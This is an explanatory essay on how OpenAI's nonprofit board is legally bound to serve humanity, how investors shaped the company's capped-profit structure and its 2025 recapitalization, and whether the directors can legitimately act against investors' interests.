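# OpenAI's nonprofit board as representative of humanity against investors

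## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to control a company with investors

A charity controls OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft and other investors own much of the company's stock, as do its employees. The charity was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025 and is now the OpenAI Foundation. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Below, "the nonprofit" means the charity and "the company" means the business it controls.

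The arrangement dates from 2019, when OpenAI wanted investors' money but also wanted its mission to come before their returns. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. People have argued since then over whether the arrangement works.

### Corporations with a purpose and no owners

An ordinary corporation belongs to its stockholders, who elect its directors. A nonprofit corporation has directors and a purpose but no stockholders. Public Counsel's *Guide to Forming a Charitable, Tax-Exempt, Nonprofit Corporation in California* (2021) defines a nonprofit as a corporation in which no one owns shares or an interest in its property, and whose income goes back into its work.

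OpenAI's founding papers follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the Delaware certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015. The certificate rules out capital stock and dedicates the corporation's property irrevocably to its charitable purposes. No director, officer or other private person may receive any of the income or assets. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

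Under the bylaws in the same filing, only the directors then in office can vote in the board's annual elections. They can also remove a fellow director at any time, with or without cause. Donors, employees and the public that the charity is supposed to benefit have no vote.

Members of such a board owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else or for a stated purpose. Directors of an ordinary business owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a charity must see that the organization honors its mission and uses its resources wisely, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Guide for Charity Board Members* (2012). The nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) similarly write in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that OpenAI's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. A charity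 has no stockholders to complain when directors neglect those duties, so mainly state officials supervise them. According to the California Attorney General's *Guide for Charities*, that oversight extends to anyone who holds charitable assets.

Since 2025 the company has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute sets no weights, which leaves the balancing to the board's discretion, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. A director meets the standard if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve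 it. Only stockholders, not the members of the public who stand to benefit, can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares between them.

In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, held that PBC directors need not maximize stockholder value even when control changes hands, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported. The board of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued because the board had not pursued the alternatives they believed would pay them most. Under the ruling, PBC directors may favor the public over investors, but nothing in the statute forces them to.

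### The founding and the Charter

The founders chose a nonprofit to be free of investors. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" and argued that research free of financial obligations could focus on a good outcome for people. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and the funders committed $1 billion. In an interview that month, which Fan and Nguyen quote, Altman said, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders." He also admitted he had very little experience with nonprofits.

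An email in which Altman sketched the governance for Musk shows how few people would speak for humanity. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Fan and Nguyen think it highly unlikely that the founders had the expertise to determine what was best for everyone else.

The early wording was also looser than the present mission. In a May 2025 letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) attributed the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity to its founders, who believed that a public charity was the best vehicle for it. The 2015 certificate mentions neither AGI nor humanity. It states the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public, with open-source release "when applicable". The launch announcement has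 also changed slightly. Conn (2015) reproduced it that day in *OpenAI Announced*, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

The present mission appears in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise the broad benefit. It also committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Keeping that commitment could cost an investor everything they had put in. But calling a duty fiduciary does not make it one in law, and the Charter names nobody who could enforce it.

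### Why the nonprofit took investors

Donations came in far below the $1 billion. OpenAI (2024), arguing for a second restructuring, reported that the nonprofit had raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud providers added computing credits and discounts, including $50 million or more each from Microsoft's Azure and from Google. The researchers had at first thought that progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on large computing clusters. They changed their minds, and by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash donated. OpenAI published that figure only in 2024, when it had an interest in showing that donations could never have been enough, but it had already said publicly in 2019 that it would need billions.

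OpenAI's nonprofit was a corporation without stock, so it had no shares to sell. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI therefore announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, which runs the business in a limited partnership. Investors and employees became limited partners, who contribute money or work without running the business. Their returns were capped, and any excess would go to the nonprofit.

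Two sets of promises protected the mission. According to OpenAI (2019), every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. This gave the Charter, previously only a web page, a contractual basis. OpenAI also promised that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The partnership raised just over $100 million in its first round, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

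### Who appointed whom, and who owned what

In March 2019 the nonprofit had eight directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while the other five, Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley, did not. Investors appointed none of the directors, but Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors. The limited partners had rights to capped returns, and the nonprofit had the right to anything the company earned beyond the caps.

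By November 2023 the chain was longer. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, that ran everything beneath it. At the bottom was the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the operating business's majority owner as a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, with Microsoft holding a minority economic interest. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not know how large a share the nonprofit had. The nonprofit's board had shrunk to six members: the same three insiders, plus D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire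 CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* three days after they had done so.

Investors then pressed for a more conventional corporate structure. They made the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 conditional on a restructuring, and Fan and Nguyen describe the terms as removing both the cap on returns and the nonprofit board's control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. By May 2025 it was proposing that the nonprofit keep control. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the final version, known as the recapitalization, took effect on 28 October 2025.

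The company is now OpenAI Group PBC, and it has ordinary, uncapped stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them, through special shares called Class N. Votes for directors therefore don't depend on how much of the company a shareholder owns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership at closing as 26% for the nonprofit, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. Further fundraising has since reduced the nonprofit's stake to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%. The nonprofit also now has a large financial interest in the stock price. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's stake at approximately $130 billion and wrote that it will be worth more the more the company succeeds.

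By November 2026 the nonprofit had eleven directors, and OpenAI classed all of them except Altman as independent. Nine of them also sit on the company's board, so the directors largely appoint themselves. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

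### Timeline to December 2026

- **8 December 2015:** OpenAI, Inc. comes into being as a Delaware nonprofit.
- **11 December 2015:** The founders announce OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves the board.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit partnership.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
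- **17 November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman.
- **22 November 2023:** Altman returns as chief executive, under a mostly new board.
- **March 2024:** Altman rejoins the board.
- **September 2024:** The board sets out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee.
- **October 2024:** Investors provide $6.6 billion on condition that the structure changes.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI publishes a plan to turn the company into a PBC.
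- **May 2025:** OpenAI revises the plan so that the nonprofit keeps control.
- **27 October 2025:** OpenAI and California's attorney general conclude their memorandum.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes the recapitalization.
- **March 2026:** The company closes a funding round that values it at $852 billion.
- **May 2026:** Musk loses a lawsuit against OpenAI because he sued too late.
- **8 June 2026:** The company confirms that it has filed to sell shares to the public.
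- **29 July 2026:** Delaware's Court of Chancery rules in the MPower case.
- **September 2026:** Altman confirms that the share sale will wait until 2027.

### The question and its five conditions

A decision might benefit humanity but lose the investors money. For example, the directors might hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, or help a rival build AGI first, as the Charter envisages. Could they make such a decision, and would it stand?

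The directors would first need a duty to humanity, since otherwise a board that sided with the investors would have done nothing wrong. They would also need the power to act on that duty, and to keep that power when people who can withdraw money or labor object. They would need to be independent, because a director who has a stake in the stock price or depends on the chief executive's goodwill may sincerely come to believe that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity. They would need reliable information, but outside directors learn what a model can do largely from the managers they supervise. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, its stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Lastly, somebody would have to be able to correct the directors, because humanity cannot vote them out. The following sections test these five conditions against what happened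 between 2019 and December 2026.

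## What a duty to all of humanity asks of a director

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have a legal duty to put humanity ahead of investors, because the law obliges them to pursue the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which is to benefit humanity. This does not make them humanity's representatives. The trustees of a children's hospital must run it for sick children, but the children don't elect them, and the trustees don't usually claim to speak for them. OpenAI's leaders have sometimes talked as if they did represent humanity. "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole," Altman said in 2017, in an interview quoted by Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. Taylor wrote in 2025 that the development of the most powerful technology must reflect "the world's collective interests".

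### The legal duty and the discretion it leaves

Under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries". They must further the mission and act with loyalty and care. Loyalty means not making decisions for their own benefit or that of anyone else outside the nonprofit's purpose. Care means informing themselves before they decide. The paragraph refers to Delaware law, so it mostly restates an existing duty. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

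Suppose managers propose to release a profitable new model. A director of the nonprofit must ask whether the release makes AGI more likely to benefit humanity, whereas a director of an ordinary business would ask whether it makes the corporation more valuable. The nonprofit's director can consider revenue, but only as a means to that end, for example because it pays for chips and safety research. OpenAI complained in December 2024 that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not for Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors and employees whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose, but couldn't favor them at the expense of that purpose.

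The line between serving humanity and serving investors is clear on paper but hard to police. The usual argument is that somebody will build AGI, so it had better be an organization with a mission. Such an organization must stay at the frontier, which costs billions, and people who supply billions expect a return. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, follows this reasoning in arguing that if OpenAI could not compete with better-funded businesses, it would be less able to ensure that AGI is beneficial. Every step may be true, but a director who accepts all of them can justify almost any decision that raises money.

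The Charter limits the argument, because under it OpenAI would "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put it more bluntly in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Yet the lawyers' letter at one point gives the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". A director whose task is to *ensure* that AGI benefits humanity could vote to stop work and help a safer rival, but the same vote would be a failure if the task were to *develop* AGI. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the binding text, uses "ensure".

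Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the Charter now settles the point, since the attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter's principles. But the statement adds that the promise to stop competing and help a rival does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the company's own certificate of incorporation.

Directors have a great deal of freedom within a charity's purpose. In *Oberly* the court also declined to second-guess the wisdom of charitable directors' decisions that are valid on their face, much as courts defer to business directors. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* describes OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as having granted their boards "outsized discretion" to weigh interests other than the shareholders'.

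Unlike a lawyer, who can ask a client what they want, a director who serves a purpose has only the wording of that purpose and the opinions of the other directors as guidance. The wording does not define "benefit", rank free access to a model today against caution about the next one, or settle how to divide the gains between countries. The directors have to decide these questions themselves and then judge whether they have followed their own decisions.

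Officials describe the beneficiaries differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". A paragraph in California's memorandum provides that the nonprofit's charitable assets in the state "benefit the People of California". In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons welcomed the continued control of OpenAI by a nonprofit focused on "Americans' best interests". These descriptions are usually compatible, but they would conflict if, for instance, the company could strengthen the United States by withholding a medical model from other countries. The directors would then have to follow the certificate, which gives Americans no priority.

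### What became of the word "safely"

In early 2026 critics accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, noticed that the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns year by year and found that OpenAI first added the word in the return for 2022. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every return before the one for 2024 had included it, but the list of wordings in the same article shows that this is wrong.

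People in this debate have also confused the certificate of incorporation with the tax return. The certificate sets the purpose that directors must serve, and the tax return describes that purpose to the Internal Revenue Service. Willison notes that the IRS can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Document | Wording on safety | Wording on profit |
|---|---|---|
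| Certificate, 2015 | None | Not organized "for the private gain of any person" |
| Tax returns for 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Certificate as amended, April 2020 | The nonprofit "may" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute" AGI | Keeps the words on private gain |
| Tax return for 2021 | The goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | As in 2016–2020 |
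| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity", along with the 2021 wording | As in 2016–2020 |
| Tax return for 2024 | None | None |

The purpose clause in the certificate has never explicitly required safety. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to intervene, quotes both versions of the clause. The 2020 version says the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it "may also" support safe development. Delaware's announcement describes the mission as "including through the safe development and distribution" of AGI, which makes safe development part of the goal rather than an option. An agreement for investors, Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), goes further and gives the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI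 is developed and benefits everyone.

OpenAI's explanation, as Gioino quotes it, is that it rephrased the mission but kept the same goal, which it planned to achieve "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". That wording matches OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of its capped-profit partnership, and the one-sentence mission dates from the 2018 Charter. OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* brought its tax filings into line with a purpose that the certificate had contained since 2020. Paragraph 3 of California's memorandum kept that purpose in place through the recapitalization. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the memorandum, and a longer passage in the return still refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity".

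So the directors' legal duty did not change when "safely" disappeared. But Ebrahim is partly right that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. The mission implies some concern for safety, since an AGI that killed large numbers of people would not benefit all of humanity, but an official can enforce an express requirement more easily than an implied one. The company's charter now helps by requiring its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, but that mission still does not explicitly mention safety.

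The other deletion, of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may matter more in a conflict with investors. Every tax return from 2016 to 2023 described OpenAI that way. The certificate still rules out private gain as the nonprofit's purpose, but OpenAI no longer tells the public each year, under penalty of perjury, that its mission does not depend on making money.

The 2020 amendment also shows that the directors have some control over the wording of their own duty. Under the OpenAI bylaws filed in 2017, the corporation's members vote on any amendment to its certificate, and the directors are the only members. But their choice of purpose is limited. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, redirecting a charity's assets involves the state attorney general and typically requires a court's approval. The court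 first decides whether the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must be as close to the old one as possible.

The petitioners argued that OpenAI had broken this principle in 2020, when it dropped its commitment to open-source research and kept using money donors had given under the old purpose. OpenAI's lawyers answered that its charitable assets had always served charitable purposes. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that it had had "one mission" since its founding, and stated that mission in the later wording. Few people seem to have noticed the amendment at the time. In March 2024, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* still quoted the 2015 purpose as current.

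### Whether the directors represent anyone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished several meanings of the word "represent". One is authorization, which means that somebody gives the representative the right to act for them. Another is accountability, which means that the representative must answer to somebody afterwards. Pitkin thought both incomplete, because neither describes what a representative should do in between. She described that activity as acting in the interest of the represented, "in a manner responsive to them".

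Humanity did not authorize OpenAI's directors and cannot remove them. The directors can still try to represent people by acting in their interest. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Altman described humanity, "not OpenAI investors", as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary. But Pitkin also required that the people represented have judgment of their own and not merely be taken care of. When they object, a representative owes them a good explanation. Anyone can object to a decision by OpenAI's board, but no procedure requires the board to reply.

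Older arguments about elected politicians distinguish a delegate, who follows the voters' instructions, from a trustee, who uses personal judgment on their behalf. OpenAI's directors can't be delegates, since nobody is in a position to instruct them. They look more like the trustee Edmund Burke described in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. Unlike OpenAI's directors, though, Burke was elected by the people he represented, and he gave up the seat in 1780 after losing their support.

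A later text of Burke's fits OpenAI better. In a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe about the exclusion of Irish Catholics from the vote, he described "virtual representation", in which trustees act in the name of people who did not choose them but whose interests and feelings they share. He doubted that it could last without some basis in actual representation. OpenAI's directors share everyone's interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would kill all of humanity. Their interests overlap much less with other people's on who gains and who loses from AI. The independent directors whom OpenAI's lawyers listed in May 2025 included a former US treasury secretary, a former head of the National Security Agency and the founder of an infrastructure investment firm. They may understand very well how AI will affect a call-center worker in Manila, but they won't face the same effects.

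Laura Montanaro, in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), argues that people nobody elected can legitimately represent others. Advocates often speak for groups that elections leave out. Montanaro distinguishes the people affected by a representative's claim from the people able to authorize the representative and demand an account. An advocacy group that claims to speak for refugees but depends on donors may end up answering to the donors. In OpenAI's case, nearly everyone alive is affected, but the people with practical power over the directors are fellow directors, state officials, and the employees and investors the company needs.

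### Proxies for people who cannot object

Future people are less able than anyone alive to influence OpenAI's decisions. A farmer in Malawi can at least complain about OpenAI, join a campaign or ask a government to act. Someone born in 2150 cannot do any of this about a decision made in 2026, though the decision may affect whether that person is born at all.

The political theorist Andrew Dobson, in *Representative Democracy and the Environment* (1996), proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations. Today's environmental sustainability movement would elect them, because he thought its aims came closest to what later generations will need. Living people would still decide what future people want, and they may assume that future people share their views. But Dobson's representatives would at least have an electorate and opponents in the same chamber arguing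 for the people alive now, while OpenAI's directors have neither.

It can be legitimate to act for people who cannot speak for themselves. A baby does not choose its guardian, and the unborn grandchildren named in a family trust do not choose the trustee, yet few people think these arrangements illegitimate. The law binds the guardian to the child's interests and forbids self-dealing, and a court can demand accounts and appoint someone else. Jennifer Rubenstein, in *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), calls the general pattern surrogate accountability, in which a third party holds a powerful actor to account on behalf of people too weak to do it themselves. The surrogate needs a standard to apply, information about what the actor did, and a way to sanction the actor. Rubenstein regards this as second best, because the people it is meant to protect usually have little power over the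 surrogate.

OpenAI's directors could be legitimate on these terms without being representatives. The law binds them to a purpose outside themselves, and someone else represents the people that purpose is meant to benefit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general serves as "the representative of beneficiaries" of a nonprofit. In this case the beneficiaries are all of humanity, though only Delaware voters elect the attorney general. The attorney general's job is to see that directors keep to the nonprofit's purpose, and an official doesn't need to be elected by everyone to notice when a director has put an investor's interests ahead of it.

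The comparison with a guardian is imperfect because humanity's interests conflict with each other, and the nonprofit's purpose includes no rule for settling those conflicts. A child's interests are mostly familiar, and a judge can tell a careful guardian from a negligent one.

### Two loyal directors and a delay

In a hypothetical case with illustrative figures, the board can release a new model that will soon make a cure possible, or delay it for more safety work. If the board delays, 10 million people now alive will die before they can receive the cure, but the safety work will cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point. Eight billion people are alive, and both directors who must vote count every life equally.

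The first director counts only people who are alive. A reduction of 0.1 percentage point, applied to 8 billion people, saves 8 million lives in expectation:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

The delay costs 10 million lives, 2 million more than it saves, so this director votes to release the model.

The second director also counts the people who will never live if humanity dies out. Write *N* for the number of future people whom extinction would prevent. The delay is then worthwhile if

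0.001 × (8 billion + *N*) > 10 million

which is true whenever *N* is more than 2 billion. That is not a large number. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, it takes about 15 years to reach. Even a heavy discount on future lives may not change the result. If the director expects 100 billion future people, the delay wins as long as each of them counts for more than a fiftieth of a living person. The second director votes to delay.

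Neither director has been disloyal. The first might hold that a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing, and that a director should not let 10 million actual people die for the sake of possible ones. Philosophers are divided on this. The nonprofit's purpose is to benefit "all of humanity", and the clause doesn't specify whether that includes people who don't yet exist. An attorney general reviewing the two votes would find that both directors had informed themselves, had no personal stake and could give a respectable reason.

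The case is easier than a real decision because the directors know the probabilities. If the safety work cut the risk by 0.125 percentage point instead of 0.1, the first director would be indifferent, and any larger cut would change that director's vote. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction that precisely. A director who leaned toward release could find a defensible estimate, or a defensible view of future people, that favored it. Investors also want the model released, because delay postpones revenue. A director under pressure from investors could therefore side with them without knowingly betraying humanity, by choosing the interpretation they prefer from several honest interpretations of humanity's interest.

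### Whom the Nonprofit Commission asked

Directors can't consult the unborn, but they could ask living people about such choices. The closest OpenAI came to consulting the public was its Nonprofit Commission, whose members it announced on 15 April 2025. The four advisers were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper editor and foundation president; Robert Ross, the former head of a California health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. Daniel Zingale, who had run California's regulator of managed health care, convened them.

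According to OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general, the Commission first asked a broad list of mission-based organizations, including every group that had signed the petition against OpenAI, how the nonprofit could make a difference in areas such as health, education, public services and scientific discovery. The letter gives the Commission's aim as helping OpenAI's technology benefit "the citizens of California and beyond". After the Commission finished its report, OpenAI's board thanked the "community leaders and frontline practitioners" who had contributed, and described the subject as "how OpenAI's philanthropy can address long-term systemic issues".

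The consultation was therefore about philanthropy. Neither the remit nor the request for input covered when to release a model, how much risk to accept, whether to slow down or who should control AGI. Most of those consulted were organizations that already do charitable work, which is sensible for a foundation deciding on its grants but would have been a very narrow way to learn what humanity wants from AGI.

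The same letter credits "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general for the board's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge of the company. It does not say who those leaders were or what they advised.

Grants were a small part of what the nonprofit could do for people. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million and had one employee, according to its tax return, while the company it controlled was selling AI to much of the world. The letter Not for Private Gain made the same point against OpenAI's earlier plan to give the nonprofit money in place of control. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good works.

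## What investors own and how they can press the board

Investors have never elected OpenAI's directors. But they and the company's employees can press the board because they supply money, computing power and skilled work that the company would struggle to replace.

### The capped-profit contract

Under the 2019 arrangement, OpenAI agreed in advance with each investor to limit their profit to a multiple of their investment. OpenAI set the limit at 100 times the investment for the first round and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress.

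Write *I* for the investment, *m* for the multiple, *P* for the total profit the company pays out and *s* for the investor's share of that profit. The investor receives the lesser of the share and the cap:

payout = min(*s* × *P*, *m* × *I*)

A hypothetical investor who put in $1 billion at the first-round multiple and has a 10% share of profits can receive at most $100 billion. If the company paid out $400 billion in total, the investor would receive $40 billion and the cap would make no difference. The investor would reach the cap at $1 trillion. At $5 trillion, a 10% share would be $500 billion, but the investor would still receive $100 billion, and the other $400 billion would go to the nonprofit.

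The real first round was much smaller, at just over $100 million, so it could return at most a little over $10 billion. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Very few startups do that well, so in an ordinary success the cap would have changed nothing for these investors. But OpenAI expected that, if it achieved its mission, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

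Later multiples were apparently much lower. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to those documents, the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were due at most about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft alone had committed $13 billion, so if the total covers all of that money, the average multiple was below eight. But The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge. At that rate, a multiple of 100 would pass 600 within ten years.

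OpenAI's 2019 announcement described only the last step in the order of payment, where the nonprofit receives the excess. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a research firm's profile, lists the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, which earned mainly through a share of profits, and finally the nonprofit. Because it was paid last, the nonprofit would have received little if the company was moderately profitable and nearly all of the profit if it was immensely profitable.

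Investors also had to accept that they might receive nothing. In the operating agreement, quoted by TechRepublic, OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since money might have a different role in a world with AGI. Under the same agreement, the company had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. In 2019 OpenAI said it would merge with an organization that shared its values even if investors got "reduced or zero payouts". An investor who lost money because of a safety decision would therefore have had little basis to sue, but could still refuse to invest in the next round.

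### What the nonprofit gave up for ordinary stock

Since the October 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the nonprofit have all held the same uncapped equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit's initial 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which put the whole company's value at about $500 billion.

A holder's percentage falls when the company sells new shares to others. In the funding round that closed in March 2026, investors agreed to put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which entitled them to about 14% of the company. Existing holders who bought nothing kept about 86% of their earlier percentage, which works out to 22.3% for the nonprofit, close to the reported 22.5%. The nonprofit's stake still rose in value, to about $192 billion. The investor newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*,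 gives Microsoft's stake in mid-2026 as about 25% rather than the 23.3% reported elsewhere, perhaps because some of the new money had not yet arrived.

The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit will receive these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will get more of them the further the price is above that threshold. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise from October 2025 would make it worth about $5 trillion.

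Whether the nonprofit's 22.5% stake is worth more than its old rights depends on how large the company becomes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the capped claims totaled an illustrative $1 trillion, that the company had to pay them in full before the nonprofit received anything, and that the company paid out its entire value at once. The stake would then be worth more than the old rights if the company's value were below about $1.29 trillion, and less if it were above that.

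| Value of the company | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 22.5% of the stock, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | $0 | $192 billion |
| $1.29 trillion | $290 billion | $290 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $675 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.25 trillion |

At a $10 trillion valuation, the nonprofit would have received 90% of the value under the caps. To match that, the warrant would have to raise its stake from 22.5% to 90%. If the capped claims totaled less than $1 trillion, the caps would have been better for the nonprofit at lower valuations too.

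Altman defended the change by arguing that such valuations had become less likely. In a May 2025 letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". If several companies build AGI and compete on price, none of them may earn enough to reach its caps, and the nonprofit would then receive no excess profit. This is a reasonable argument for the nonprofit to take stock instead. But if the caps were unlikely to matter, investors should have been willing to keep them, and they made billions of dollars conditional on changing the structure. Investors with low multiples had the most reason to object to the caps, because they could have reached theirs in an ordinary success.

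The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had perhaps transferred more of the public's wealth to private owners than any charity before it. The blogger thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, and quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who replied that companies such as Patagonia and Anthropic have the same corporate structure. This supports the use of a PBC but doesn't address the size of the nonprofit's share. A better defense is that OpenAI might never have become so valuable if the caps had remained, because investors would have supplied less money. Nobody can check that, and the table doesn't account for it because it assumes the same valuation under both systems.

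### Money with conditions attached

An investor who pays in stages can press a board without a vote or a lawsuit by withholding the next payment. OpenAI's investors used this method in 2024 and 2025. To raise $6.6 billion in October 2024, OpenAI reportedly promised to become a PBC within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. In 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that nearly half of it depended on the restructuring.

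The exact terms are uncertain because they come from press reports about private contracts. Obsolete puts the amount at risk at $26.6 billion (all of the 2024 round and half of the 2025 round) plus interest. Investors could reportedly reclaim it if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* gives a smaller figure of as much as $10 billion, which OpenAI would have lost if it had not converted by the end of 2025. The restructuring also needed Microsoft's consent, according to the same article.

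In 2025, a director who thought the caps on investors' profits were better for humanity would have had to weigh keeping them against a possible loss of up to $10 billion by one account and $26.6 billion by another. OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months before the end-of-year deadline. Investor pressure changed who receives the profits more than who formally makes the decisions, since the caps were removed but the nonprofit kept control.

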